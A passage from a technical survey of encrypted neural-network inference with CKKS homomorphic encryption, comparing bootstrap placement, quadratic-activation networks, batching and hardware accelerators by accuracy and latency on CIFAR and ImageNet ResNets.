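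Ebel and colleagues allow bootstraps between layers and between the polynomials of a composite activation, but not inside a polynomial. Partway through a polynomial, the server holds several intermediate ciphertexts, such as x², x⁴ and x⁸, and would have to bootstrap all of them. This restriction also keeps the graph small. Orion finds its bootstrap placement in 1.94 seconds for ResNet-20, 11 seconds for ResNet-110 and 151 seconds for a 1,202-layer ResNet.

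### What residual connections change

In a ResNet block, the input x takes two routes to the addition, a main route through the convolutions and a direct route that skips them. Suppose x enters at level 0. The server bootstraps on the main route and computes the convolutions and activations, and the result reaches the addition at level 2. The copy of x on the direct route is still at level 0. The server can bootstrap the copy too, or throw away the two levels on the main route and bootstrap again after the addition. It could also bootstrap x once before the routes split, although the main route might not need a bootstrap that early.

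Solving the two routes separately could produce different levels for x at the start or for the sum at the end. For each pair of starting and ending levels, Orion therefore finds the shortest path along each route and adds the two times. It then replaces the block with a single connection for each pair, which makes the network a plain chain again. An accurate ReLU has the same structure, because the server must keep x until it has computed x's sign, so Orion solves the ReLUs first and then the blocks around them. Orion does not handle networks whose residual connections overlap.

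In tests on TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 needed 61 bootstraps, while the deeper MobileNet needed only 42. Ebel and colleagues attribute the difference to MobileNet's lack of residual connections, though ResNet-18 is also a much larger network.

### Other ways to place bootstraps

*Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted language models, compares Orion's bootstrap placement with that of the compilers Fhelipe and Dacapo. Fhelipe chooses levels by dynamic programming, which builds the best solution step by step, much as in the table above, but it ignores the residual connections and may miss the best placement. Dacapo narrows the possible positions to a set of candidates, then estimates the latency of different combinations. *Cachemir* considers Orion's method the best of the three but criticizes it for placing bootstraps only between layers.

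Ebel and colleagues report that Orion uses about as many bootstraps as Dacapo but decides where to place them much faster. Their speedups imply that Dacapo's search took about 16 seconds for ResNet-20 and 17 minutes for AlexNet, an older classifier, while Orion's took 0.82 seconds for AlexNet. A service searches only once per network, so customers would not notice the difference. They would notice Fhelipe's placement, which used 58 bootstraps on ResNet-20 compared with Orion's 37. A run took 1,468 seconds with Fhelipe and 618 with Orion, although slower convolutions account for about 305 of the extra seconds.

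*ANT-ACE* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) places bootstraps without a search. Its compiler puts one before each ReLU, as MPCNN does, but saves time by restoring only as many levels as the network will use before the next bootstrap. The compiled ResNets ran 2.24 times as fast as a version experts wrote by hand, though the compiler's other optimizations contributed to the speedup.

### Orion on CIFAR-10

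Ebel and colleagues tested Orion with the precise ReLU chain and with SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)).

A single polynomial of degree 127 approximates SiLU and takes seven levels, half as many as the ReLU chain. All runs used one thread of an Intel Xeon server with 512 GB of memory.

| Network | Activation | Depth | Bootstraps | Accuracy, unencrypted | Accuracy, encrypted sample | Latency |
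|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | ReLU | 287 | 37 | 93.21% | 93.4% | 618 s |
| ResNet-20 | SiLU | 154 | 19 | 92.61% | 91.7% | 301 s |
| VGG-16 | ReLU | 227 | 28 | 94.53% | 94.5% | 589 s |
| VGG-16 | SiLU | 137 | 14 | 92.27% | 93.6% | 397 s |

Encrypted accuracy was measured on only 1,000 test images, so the standard errors are 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. Sampling error can explain why VGG-16 with SiLU appears to gain 1.3 points from encryption and ResNet-20 with SiLU appears to lose 0.9. The ResNet-20's encrypted outputs differed from its unencrypted ones by less than 0.0001 on average, far too little to change the labels of nine images in a thousand.

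The unencrypted accuracies are therefore the better guide to how much SiLU reduces accuracy. With SiLU, ResNet-20 loses 0.6 points and runs 317 seconds faster. The trade-off is much worse for VGG-16, which loses 2.3 points and runs only 191 seconds faster. VGG-16 has larger convolutions, which SiLU does not speed up.

### Why the counts do not compare

MPCNN uses 18 bootstraps to run ResNet-20 and Orion uses 37, although both use the same ReLU approximation. MPCNN's 16 usable levels are enough for one layer, but Orion has only ten. Its convolutions take one level and its ReLUs take 14, so a layer needs 15 levels and therefore two bootstraps. Only the first ReLU needs just one, so the total for 19 ReLUs is 2 × 19 − 1 = 37. The same formula matches Orion's counts for ResNet-32 (61), ResNet-44 (85) and ResNet-110 (217). With SiLU, a layer needs eight levels, so one bootstrap is enough.

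Ebel and colleagues chose ten levels as a compromise. More levels would mean fewer bootstraps, but each bootstrap and the layers after it would be slower.

Other designs have different level budgets. *HyPHEN* restores six levels with each bootstrap, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) has 13 available after one. The number of values in each bootstrap also varies. A lower bootstrap count indicates a faster network only if the parameters are the same, as they were when Ao and Boddeti compared AutoFHE with MPCNN and AESPA. Orion uses 37 bootstraps and Fhelipe 58, but this difference is weak evidence about placement alone if the two compilers work with different budgets.

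### Fitting a whole network into the initial levels

Orion's CIFAR-10 networks are too deep for leveled evaluation at the usual ring degree. Its ResNet-20 with SiLU has a depth of 154, so at 40 bits per level it would need a modulus of about 6,200 bits. A ring degree of 65,536 allows about 1,750 bits at the usual security standard, so the ring degree would have to be four times as large.

Chielle and colleagues reduced the multiplicative depth instead. The deepest networks earlier researchers had run without bootstrapping were AlexNet and VGG-11. PAPER runs VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, with quadratic activations and other changes that make each layer use fewer levels.

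### Training the quadratic networks

PAPER keeps the inputs of its quadratics between −2 and 2 by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification error + ζ · average over all layers of ‖z − clip(z)‖.

Here z is the list of inputs to one layer's activations, and clip(z) moves every value outside the range to the nearer end. If the inputs are 1.5, 5 and −6, they exceed the range by 0, 3 and 4, and the penalty for that layer is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The weight ζ is 0.001 for every network.

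Unlike PILLAR's exponential penalty, this one rises in proportion to how far a value is outside the range, so its gradient doesn't explode when the value is far out. Early in training, many layers can be out of range at once, and the penalty may swamp the classification error. Chielle and colleagues therefore start the penalty at 1% of its full weight and raise it over four epochs. They also clip the values during training, as PILLAR does.

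The range from −2 to 2 suits the networks because most inputs to ReLU fall within it. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, widening the range to −10 to 10 reduced the average accuracy from 93.50% to 91.25%. A quadratic fits ReLU less closely over a wider range.

### From 97 levels to 20

Chielle and colleagues count the levels for each network, starting from PILLAR's quartic activation.

| Network | Quartic | Quadratic | With node fusing | With weight redistribution | With tower reuse |
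|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 79 | 64 | 51 | 31 | 16 |
| ResNet-18 | 87 | 70 | 53 | 35 | 18 |
| ResNet-20 | 97 | 78 | 59 | 39 | 20 |
| ResNet-32 | 157 | 126 | 95 | 63 | 32 |

ResNet-20 has 19 convolutions, 19 batch normalizations and 19 activations, plus average pooling and a fully connected layer. With the quartic, each activation takes three levels and each other operation takes one, for a total of 97. A quadratic takes two levels per activation, which saves 19 levels across the network.

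*Node fusing* replaces several consecutive operations with one. A familiar example is folding batch normalization into a convolution. PAPER also fuses operations where a residual connection ends. If the activation is c₂z² + c₁z + c₀ and its input is z = b₁x + b₀ + y, where b₁x + b₀ is a normalized value and y is the shortcut value, the server can evaluate a single quadratic in x and y. This quadratic includes the terms c₂b₁²x², c₂y² and 2c₂b₁xy. It gives the same result without using a level for the normalization.

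*Weight redistribution* removes the multiplication by the leading coefficient. In the quadratic used earlier,

0.2x² + 0.5x + 0.2 = 0.2 · (x² + 2.5x + 1),

the server computes only the bracket and the owner multiplies the next layer's weights by 0.2. The products x · x and 2.5 · x do not depend on each other, so the bracket takes one level. Average pooling changes in the same way. The server adds up the values without dividing, and the next layer's weights absorb the division. If an activation feeds both a convolution and a residual connection, the owner has to correct both routes.

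Redistribution would bring ResNet-20 to 39 levels even without node fusing, because it also reduces batch normalization to an addition. Fusing still saves operations.

Part of the total reduction from 97 to 20 levels comes from folding batch normalization into the convolutions, which most encrypted networks already do. With that folding, the quartic network would start at 78 levels, and the reduction would be a factor of 3.9 instead of almost five.

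### Smaller scaling factors

The last step in the table, *tower reuse*, halves the number of primes in the modulus but hardly changes its size. PAPER uses primes close to the square of the scaling factor Δ, rather than to Δ itself, and rescales only after every second multiplication.

For ResNet-20, the scale Δ is 2^21. The activation squares its input, which raises the scale to 2^42. The convolution then multiplies by weights scaled by 2^21, which raises it to 2^63. Dividing by one 42-bit prime brings the scale back to 2^21. A layer therefore uses a single prime for both its activation and its convolution, and halving the number of primes makes most operations faster.

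Tower reuse also makes such a small scaling factor possible. Each prime must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by twice the ring degree, which is 65,536 here. Only 48 numbers between 2^20 and 2^22 meet this condition, and most of them are not prime. There are therefore fewer than 39 different primes of about the right size, whereas there are plenty around 2^42.

With Δ at the more common 2^40, a depth of 39 would require a modulus of about 1,560 bits and a ring degree of 65,536. PAPER's modulus for ResNet-20 has 862 bits, so a ring degree of 32,768 is enough. The estimated security of this setup is 124 bits, slightly below the usual 128. ResNet-32 needs a 1,691-bit modulus and the larger ring degree.

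### Several networks in one ciphertext

PAPER gives each channel its own ciphertext. The same arrangement forced the ResNet-20 of 2021 to bootstrap more than a thousand times, but that drawback disappears in a network without bootstraps. The server can also sum channels by adding ciphertexts, with no rotations. However, a CIFAR channel has only 1,024 values, and even the smaller ring has 16,384 slots, so each channel fills at most a sixteenth of its ciphertext.

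Chielle and colleagues fill empty slots by training two or four networks of the same design from different random starting points and giving each its own part of the slots. Every operation then acts on all the networks at once. Averaging their class scores evens out some of their individual errors. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.06% with one network to 94.71% with two and 95.04% with four. All three versions took about 1,885 seconds.

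Most of that time went into preparing weights. Before the server can multiply a ciphertext by a weight, it has to encode the weight as a vector, with zeros at the edges of the image. With one channel per ciphertext, a convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights to encode. Storing all the encoded weights of a network would take too much memory.

*Parameter clustering* limits the number of different weights. Within a layer, weights in the same column of their filters can share an encoded vector if they are equal. PAPER groups the weights in each column into clusters and replaces every weight with the average of its cluster. With 64 clusters per column, a layer needs 3 × 64 = 192 encoded vectors. ResNet-20 then takes 314 seconds, and its accuracy falls by 0.05 points, to 94.01%. With eight clusters the accuracy is 85%, and with four it is close to guessing.

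Clustering works less well with several networks because each encoded vector has to hold one weight from every network. Two networks therefore need clusters of weight pairs. For ResNet-20, 64 such clusters give 92.52% accuracy and 1,024 give 95.08%. With four networks, 64 clusters give 12.79%.

### PAPER's accuracy and latency

The tests ran on a server with two 64-core AMD processors and 2 terabytes of memory. The accuracies are averages over repeated training runs. The table shows the 64-cluster setting for the single networks (128 clusters on TinyImageNet) and the main result with the highest accuracy for the pairs.

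| Test set | Network | One ReLU network | Two ReLU networks | PAPER, one network | PAPER, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.57% | 93.03% | 90.26%, 966 s | 91.42%, 1,881 s |
| | ResNet-18 | 94.57% | 95.29% | 93.62%, 504 s | 94.73%, 1,164 s |
| | ResNet-20 | 94.84% | 95.57% | 94.01%, 314 s | 95.08%, 611 s |
| | ResNet-32 | 95.23% | 95.59% | 93.75%, 1,833 s | 94.76%, 3,093 s |
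| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.22% | 78.20% | 74.31%, 520 s | 76.82%, 1,202 s |
| | ResNet-20 | 74.96% | 77.80% | 73.68%, 323 s | 77.16%, 690 s |
| | ResNet-32 | 76.58% | 78.43% | 73.49%, 1,803 s | 77.24%, 3,797 s |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-32 | 61.37% | 65.33% | 56.47%, 2,088 s | 62.13%, 4,054 s |

Chielle and colleagues say that PAPER closes the accuracy gap to ReLU. In most rows it does, if one compares two polynomial networks with one ReLU network. That comparison may be the relevant one for a customer, since an unencrypted service would often run only one network, but it doesn't show that quadratics are as accurate as ReLU. Two ReLU networks are still more accurate than two polynomial ones in every row, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on the CIFAR sets and by 3.2 on TinyImageNet.

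Accuracy is also hard to compare with AutoFHE and MPCNN, because PAPER starts from better networks. Its ResNet-20 reaches 94.84% with ReLU, against 92.66% for AutoFHE's, which suggests wider layers or better training. Compared with their own ReLU versions, one PAPER network loses 0.8 points and AutoFHE's ResNet-20 with five bootstraps loses 0.7. On CIFAR-100, PAPER's single ResNet-32 loses 3.1 points, while AutoFHE's gains half a point.

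### Is it faster without bootstraps?

The table compares PAPER's times for one CIFAR-10 image with those of MPCNN and AutoFHE, which Chielle and colleagues re-ran on the same server.

| Method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 |
|---|---|---|
| MPCNN | 2,748 s | 4,392 s |
| AutoFHE, fewest bootstraps | 1,173 s | 1,939 s |
| PAPER, no clustering | 1,886 s | 9,405 s |
| PAPER, 64 clusters | 314 s | 1,833 s |

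Removing the bootstraps did not by itself make PAPER faster than AutoFHE. Without clustering, PAPER's ResNet-32 took more than twice as long as MPCNN with its 30 bootstraps. Packing one channel per ciphertext requires a very large number of multiplications, and the early layers run at the full modulus. With clustering, ResNet-20 is almost four times as fast as AutoFHE's version, but ResNet-32 is only about 5% faster than AutoFHE's. ResNet-32 has 12 more layers than ResNet-20 and takes nearly six times as long, mainly because it needs twice the ring degree and 32 primes instead of 20.

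Orion compares better with PAPER than MPCNN does. Its ResNet-20 with SiLU takes 301 seconds with 19 bootstraps, on one thread of a different machine, while PAPER's takes 314 seconds on a server with 128 cores. If PAPER used many of those cores, Orion does much less computing for about the same latency, though its network is 1.4 points less accurate. MPCNN's 2,748 seconds on the server are close to the 2,271 that its designers measured on a single thread, so it probably used few of the cores. Part of PAPER's speed advantage over MPCNN could therefore come from running in parallel.

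Memory is another obstacle. The ResNet-20 runs in the accuracy table used 172 to 259 gigabytes, compared with 290 for MPCNN and AutoFHE. VGG-16 used about 650 to 680 gigabytes, and ResNet-32 used from 795 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

Networks much deeper than ResNet-32 would need an even larger ring or a bootstrap. Chielle and colleagues estimate, but have not yet tested, that one bootstrap would support about 50 layers. The bootstrap would use 14 of ResNet-32's 32 levels, leaving 18 for additional layers at one level each.

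## How long does one encrypted image take today?

In late 2026, a ResNet-20 can classify one encrypted CIFAR-10 image in about two thirds of a second on a fast graphics card (GPU), about ten seconds on an AI accelerator, and roughly 30 seconds to 15 minutes on ordinary processors. The range comes partly from better methods and partly from differences in hardware, security settings and what researchers count as running time.

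### How to read a published time

An amortized latency, such as the 45 seconds of AutoFHE's fastest ResNet-20, is a batch's total time divided by its number of images, so a customer would wait longer than that. A fair comparison therefore needs the same batch size, number of threads, security level, accuracy, number of test images and way of counting key-loading time.

The same network can run at quite different speeds on different processors. Ebel and colleagues measured 618 seconds for Orion's ResNet-20, with 37 bootstraps, on one thread of a server. In *FHEON*, Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy timed Orion at 507 seconds on a 12-core desktop processor. A ResNet-20 also with 37 bootstraps took 394 seconds on the baseline processor in *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026). Rovida and Leporati's design took 410 seconds on the 12-core desktop processor, compared with the 331 seconds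 they had reported.

Weaker security settings make every operation faster. FHEON, a framework by Njungle and colleagues, runs its ResNets and VGGs with a ring degree of 32,768 and a modulus of 50 + 25 × 46 = 1,200 bits, not counting the extra primes for key conversion. Köstler and Guimarães give 868 bits, including the extra primes, as the largest modulus that provides 128-bit security at that ring degree. FHEON's times were therefore measured at a security level well below the usual 128-bit standard. Meeting that standard with the same number of levels would require doubling the ring degree, which would slow the run.

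A network's measured accuracy can change when another team re-runs it. The FHEON comparison lists Orion's ResNet-20 at 87.05%, while Ebel and colleagues measured 93.4% on encrypted images, so the two teams may not have timed the same weights and settings. Small test samples add uncertainty. FHEON's own ResNet-20 reached 92.2% on 560 encrypted images, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and its VGG-16 was tested on 150 images, with a standard error of 2.8 points.

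Timings also start at different moments. *HyPHEN* starts timing once all weights and encrypted inputs are in memory, and excludes the customer's encryption and decryption. FHEON loads its keys in blocks during the run. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NPUFHE*, measured how key loading can affect speed on Huawei's Ascend AI accelerator. At first, only some of the rotation keys fit in the chip's memory, so each bootstrap had to fetch 16.85 gigabytes from the host computer and took 1.29 seconds. Halving the size of the stored keys cut the transfer to 2.72 gigabytes and the bootstrap to 0.79 seconds.

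### ResNet-20 and VGG side by side

The table below contains only measured times, all for CIFAR-10. The batched runs come from *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026), which extended FHEON to classify up to 512 images together. Accelerator times come from NPUFHE and two other systems from November 2026: *AscendFHE* (2026), which also uses Huawei's chips, and *DuetFHE* (2026), which uses GPUs. For a single image, latency and amortized latency are the same.

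| ResNet-20 | Hardware | Images per run | Bootstraps | Accuracy, encrypted | Latency | Amortized latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCNN | CPU, 1 thread | 1 | 18 | 91.31% | 2,271 s | |
| AutoFHE, fewest bootstraps | CPU, 96 threads | 96 | 5 | 91.96% | 4,295 s | 45 s |
| NPUFHE, CPU baseline | Kunpeng 920, 1 thread | 1 | 19 | 92.21% | 811 s | |
| Orion, ReLU | Xeon, 1 thread | 1 | 37 | 93.4% | 618 s | |
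| FHEON | Ryzen 9, 12 cores | 1 | 21 | 92.2% | 403 s | |
| PAPER, 64 clusters | Two AMD CPUs, 128 cores | 1 | 0 | 94.01% | 314 s | |
| Orion, SiLU | Xeon, 1 thread | 1 | 19 | 91.7% | 301 s | |
| *HyPHEN* | CPU, 64 threads | 1 | 10 | 92.17% | 37.6 s | |
| Batched FHEON | Xeon, 32 threads | 32 | – | 92.2% | 936 s | 29.3 s |
| Batched FHEON | Xeon, 32 threads | 512 | – | 92.2% | 4,540 s | 8.86 s |
| FPGA offload | CPU with FPGA | 1 | 37 | – | 191 s | |
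| *AscendFHE* | Ascend 910B3 | 1 | – | – | 10.1 s | |
| NPUFHE | Ascend 910B4 | 1 | 19 | 92.21% | 9.87 s | |
| *HyPHEN* | GPU | 1 | 10 | 92.17% | 1.40 s | |
| *DuetFHE* | RTX 5090 GPU | 2 | – | – | 0.65 s | 0.33 s |

Fewer teams have timed a VGG, and these runs all used CPUs.

| VGG | Hardware | Images per run | Bootstraps | Accuracy, encrypted | Latency | Amortized latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
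| VGG-11, AutoFHE | 96 threads | 96 | 4 | 90.69% | 2,879 s | 30 s |
| VGG-11, FHEON | 12 cores | 1 | 11 or 15 | 86.0% | 1,647 s | |
| VGG-16, FHEON | 12 cores | 1 | 15 or 18 | 86.0% | 2,232 s | |
| VGG-16, PAPER | 128 cores | 1 | 0 | 90.26% | 966 s | |
| VGG-16, Orion, ReLU | 1 thread | 1 | 28 | 94.5% | 589 s | |

The best-supported claim for FHEON is that it can run a ResNet-20 on a desktop computer in under seven minutes, at reduced security. On the desktop used by Njungle and colleagues, it was 104 seconds faster than Orion and seven seconds faster than Rovida and Leporati's design. They write that FHEON outperforms all earlier systems in latency, but they also cite a 255-second run by Kim and Guyot from 2023, and HyPHEN's run on 64 threads was more than ten times as fast as FHEON's.

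HyPHEN has the shortest CPU latency in the table, at 37.6 seconds, but it uses 64 threads, for a total of about 2,400 thread-seconds. Orion with SiLU uses 301 thread-seconds. HyPHEN would be the better choice for a single image, but for a long queue, running many copies of Orion might classify more images per hour. The gain would be smaller than the ratio of these totals because copies on one machine compete for memory.

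FHEON's VGG-16 takes more than five times as long as its ResNet-20, even though it needs fewer bootstraps. The fully connected layers are a likely reason, because FHEON computes each of their outputs separately and its VGGs have two such layers with 1,024 outputs each. Orion runs VGG-16 slightly faster than ResNet-20, so a VGG isn't necessarily slower under encryption.

### Why a batch does not help one customer

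MPCNN puts all the channels of one image into a ciphertext. The batched version of FHEON instead fills each ciphertext with the same channel from many images, an arrangement from earlier work by Cheon, Kang and colleagues. A CIFAR channel has 1,024 pixels, so a ciphertext with 32,768 slots holds the red channels of 32 images. Two more ciphertexts hold the green and blue channels.

Multiplying the first ciphertext by a weight applies that weight to all 32 images. As in PAPER, adding up channels requires no rotations. Every channel needs its own bootstraps, as in the four-hour design of 2021, but here each bootstrap processes 32 images at once.

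ResNet-20 shrinks the images twice, each time freeing three quarters of the ciphertext slots. Njungle and colleagues fill the free slots with more images. The server runs the first stage of the network four times, on 32 images each time, and then merges the results into full ciphertexts holding 128 images. Merging four of these groups before the third stage gives a batch of 512, for which the server runs the first stage 16 times, the second four times and the third once.

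| Ring degree | Images in the batch | Latency | Amortized latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 16 | 442 s | 27.6 s |
| 32,768 | 64 | 691 s | 10.8 s |
| 32,768 | 256 | 2,140 s | 8.36 s |
| 65,536 | 32 | 936 s | 29.3 s |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1,464 s | 11.4 s |
| 65,536 | 512 | 4,540 s | 8.86 s |

The runs with a ring degree of 32,768 use the same modulus as FHEON and have the same security problem. At 65,536, the security limit on the modulus is about 1,750 bits, which is enough for the 1,200-bit modulus and the extra primes, so 8.86 seconds is the better figure to quote. Cheon, Kang and colleagues reported 15.76 seconds, also with 512 images but on 40 cores instead of 32.

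Increasing the batch from 32 images to 512 cuts the server's time per image by a factor of 3.3, but it lengthens the wait from 16 minutes to 76. A customer who sends one photograph gains nothing from either batch size, because the server performs the same operations whether the other places hold photographs or zeros. Even in the smaller batch, one image takes as long as 32. The server also has to wait for a batch to fill before it can start. If one image arrives every minute, collecting 512 takes eight and a half hours.

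All the values in a ciphertext are encrypted under the same secret key, so the images in such a batch have to come from one key holder. A hospital could batch hundreds of its own scans, but a service could not batch photographs from 512 different users. AutoFHE's batches don't have this restriction, because each image has its own ciphertexts and its own thread.

The paper also lists a second, longer time for each batch, which is 14,531 seconds for 512 images. It calls this bootstrapping latency in one place and total batch processing time in another. If the figure is bootstrapping time summed over parallel threads, that would explain why it exceeds the latency. If it were the actual wait, the amortized latency would be 28 seconds per image instead of 8.86.

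### Accelerators that researchers have measured

Most of the work in CKKS is multiplying very long polynomials. Software does this with the *number-theoretic transform* (NTT), a Fourier transform on whole numbers. After the transform, multiplying two polynomials only requires multiplying matching entries. Much accelerator research tries to make the NTT faster.

*End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* moves only the number-theoretic transform (NTT) to an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A ResNet-20 run calls the transform about 41,500 times, and the offload cuts the run from 394 to 191 seconds. An infinitely fast transform would make the run only 2.53 times as fast, because other work takes about 40% of the original time. The VGG-16 in these tests needed 28 bootstraps and about 37,300 calls to the transform. Across all the networks tested, the offload made runs 1.81 to 2.08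 times as fast.

AI accelerators are built to multiply matrices of small numbers, but encryption needs exact arithmetic on large ones. The Ascend 910B4 can perform about 541 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, but only about 4 trillion on 32-bit integers. NPUFHE therefore uses 28-bit primes and splits each number into four 7-bit digits. Multiplying two numbers this way takes 16 small products, which is still worthwhile because the chip computes small products 128 times as fast.

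The slower part of the chip then combines the digits and takes remainders. Ke and colleagues skip some of these remainders by letting intermediate results grow to six digits before the next matrix multiplication. They also divide the work more evenly among the 40 workers the chip has for these tasks. Each prime in the modulus gives one task, so with 41 primes, one worker would get a second task while the others sat idle. Splitting the last task into 16 pieces cuts the time for that transform from 1.52 to 1.13 milliseconds.

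ResNet-20 classifies one encrypted image in 9.87 seconds, compared with 810.7 seconds on one core of a Kunpeng 920 processor. Both runs classified 92.21% of the test images correctly, and the unencrypted network classified 92.41% correctly. The activation function is a degree-59 polynomial that uses seven multiplicative levels, about half as many as the chain of polynomials that closely approximates ReLU.

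The 82-fold speedup depends heavily on a slow baseline. Bootstrapping a full ciphertext took 295 seconds on the Kunpeng core, while Köstler and Guimarães put a conventional bootstrap at about nine seconds on a single core. The parameters differ, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 33. The Ascend chip bootstrapped a full ciphertext in 0.95 seconds, about as long as 32 ordinary cores take.

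*AscendFHE* reports almost the same ResNet-20 time, 10.11 seconds, with a bootstrap that takes only 0.19 seconds. Its optimizations made the bootstrap 4.6 times as fast as the baseline on the same chip but the ResNet only twice as fast, so a fast bootstrap is weak evidence that the whole network runs fast.

GPUs are faster still. In 2023, HyPHEN's GPU version took 1.40 seconds to classify one encrypted image with ResNet-20, 2.17 with ResNet-32 and 2.96 with ResNet-44. For ResNet-20, that is 27 times as fast as the same method on 64 CPU threads. Bootstrapping took 0.83 of the 1.40 seconds, and convolutions took 0.52.

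*DuetFHE* reports the shortest time in the table, 651 milliseconds for two images on an RTX 5090 and 655 on an RTX PRO 6000. The network uses AESPA's quadratic activation. Each CKKS slot can hold a complex number, so one image can go into the real parts and another into the imaginary parts. Convolutions with real weights leave the two images separate, but squaring would mix them:

(x + iy)² = x² − y² + 2ixy.

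DuetFHE's compiler arranges the activations so that each image's values are squared separately while both images stay in the same ciphertext. The largest output error is about 0.000006 on a normalized scale, so encryption should rarely change a label.

The shared ciphertext again improves throughput. Two separate runs would take 2.06 times as long as one shared run, or about 1.34 seconds, so one image alone takes about 0.67 seconds. A customer with a single photograph would wait about as long with the shared ciphertext as without it.

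### Accelerators that exist in simulation

Some of the most impressive accelerator figures come from simulations. *FHECore* (2026) proposes a new unit for Nvidia's A100 GPU. In simulation, the unit reduces the number of instructions in a ResNet run from 557 billion to 295 billion. The paper calculates latency from the simulated number of clock cycles and an assumed clock speed. It also reports that bootstrapping time, divided by the number of primes left afterwards, falls from 52.3 to 27.3 milliseconds.

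Times for SHARP, a chip design dedicated to homomorphic encryption, also come from simulation. *The Future of Fully Homomorphic Encryption System* (2025) runs ResNet-20 on the simulator that SHARP's designers used, and connects it to a simulated cluster of servers to study the effect of loading data from storage. These transfers often move dozens or hundreds of megabytes at a time, so even a very fast chip may spend much of its time waiting for data. HyPHEN's designers expect dedicated chips to be two to three orders of magnitude faster, but note that these designs use the same kind of memory as GPUs and have the same capacity limits. Chip designers can use simulated times to guide their work, but a service cannot promise those times to customers.

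### A bootstrap that uses many cores

Conventional bootstrapping gains little from extra processor cores. TUTTI, a method Köstler and Guimarães published in November 2026, splits the work into parts that can run in parallel.

TUTTI turns each number x into the complex number e^(2πix/q₀), a point on a circle called a *root of unity*. Adding q₀ to x moves the point once around the circle, back to where it started, so unwanted multiples of q₀ disappear without the polynomial that a conventional bootstrap needs.

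Suppose q₀ is 100. Decryption adds up some of the ciphertext's coefficients, and the secret key determines which ones. If the key selects 42, 81 and 84, the sum is 207 and the message is the remainder, 7. The server finds it as follows:

1. It turns every coefficient into a point on the circle. It can do this because the coefficients are visible to it.
2. It multiplies each point by an encrypted bit, which is 1 if the key selects that coefficient and 0 otherwise. The key consists of blocks with exactly one 1 each, so adding up the products in a block leaves the one selected point, still encrypted.
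3. It multiplies the selected points from all the blocks. This adds their angles and gives the point for 207, which is also the point for 7.
4. It takes the imaginary part and rescales it, which gives 6.78, the same value as the sine in a conventional bootstrap. The result is more accurate when the message is smaller relative to q₀.

TUTTI's main settings use 64 blocks. Multiplying 64 points in pairs takes six rounds and therefore six levels.

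An earlier method, SPRU, stores the 64 points for one value in 64 slots of the same ciphertext and multiplies them using rotations. TUTTI puts them into 64 separate ciphertexts, called *accumulators*, and multiplies these slot by slot, so each slot can be used for a different value. Building the accumulators takes 2,048 or 4,096 multiplications, depending on the setting. These multiplications are independent, so the server can spread them over many cores.

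Köstler and Guimarães compared TUTTI with SHIP on the same machine. SHIP is a parallel method from 2025 that also uses roots of unity. It finds the selected points by rotating them according to the encrypted key, which takes several steps in sequence.

| Values refreshed | Levels restored | TUTTI's precision | TUTTI, 32 threads | TUTTI, 192 threads | SHIP, 32 threads | SHIP, 192 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
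| 4,096 | 1 | 4.9 bits | 73 ms | 46 ms | 132 ms | 84 ms |
| 8,192 | 1 | 17.0 bits | 260 ms | 113 ms | 186 ms | 163 ms |
| 8,192 | 9 | 5.2 bits | 257 ms | 110 ms | 491 ms | 211 ms |
| 16,384 | 9 | 18.4 bits | 1,152 ms | 424 ms | 959 ms | 651 ms |

Per core, a conventional bootstrap on 32 cores refreshes two to four times as many values per second as TUTTI does in its 46- and 83-millisecond runs. With 32 threads and high precision, TUTTI refreshes half as many values as the conventional method and takes slightly longer than that method's 1.09 seconds. TUTTI's advantage is low latency on a machine with many free cores.

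A ResNet would also have few levels available. The precise ReLU chain uses 14 levels, so if bootstrapping restored nine, the server would have to bootstrap in the middle of every ReLU and again before the next one. Nine levels would be enough for two layers with quadratic activations, which use four levels each. If bootstrapping restored only one level, the server would have to bootstrap after almost every multiplication.

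Precision is another constraint. At 5.2 bits, the largest error is about 0.03 for values between −1 and 1. The ReLU inputs in Ao and Boddeti's ResNet-20 range up to about 21, so scaling them down to that range and back could raise the error to 0.6. The setting in the last row is far more precise and handles 16,384 values, the same number that ResNet-20's first layer outputs.

Köstler and Guimarães timed only bootstraps and did not run a ResNet. Multiplying 424 milliseconds by the number of bootstraps would not give a ResNet's latency, because the convolutions and activations would need new packings and parameters, and their running times with those are unknown.

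## Do the results hold for larger photographs?

Nearly all the times given so far are for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Teams have also run encrypted ResNets on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet. One run took 15 seconds on a GPU, and another took nine hours on one processor thread. The 15-second run has no reported accuracy. The best of the other networks lose little accuracy, but researchers have measured that loss almost entirely on unencrypted images.

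### From half a ciphertext to 25

A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image. One colour channel has 50,176 values, too many for the 32,768 slots of a ciphertext. The outputs of the network's layers are also larger. ResNet-20's first layer outputs 16,384 values, which fill half a ciphertext, while ResNet-50's outputs 64 channels of 112 by 112 values, which fill at least 25 ciphertexts. Each ciphertext needs its own bootstrap.

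Ebel and colleagues ran four ResNets with the SiLU activation on one thread.

| Network | Pixels per side | Arithmetic operations | Rotations | Bootstraps | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 41 million | 836 | 19 | 5 min |
| ResNet-18 | 64 | 2,260 million | 10,838 | 61 | 24 min |
| ResNet-34 | 224 | 3,670 million | 48,108 | 146 | 3.98 h |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 4,110 million | 143,217 | 351 | 8.98 h |

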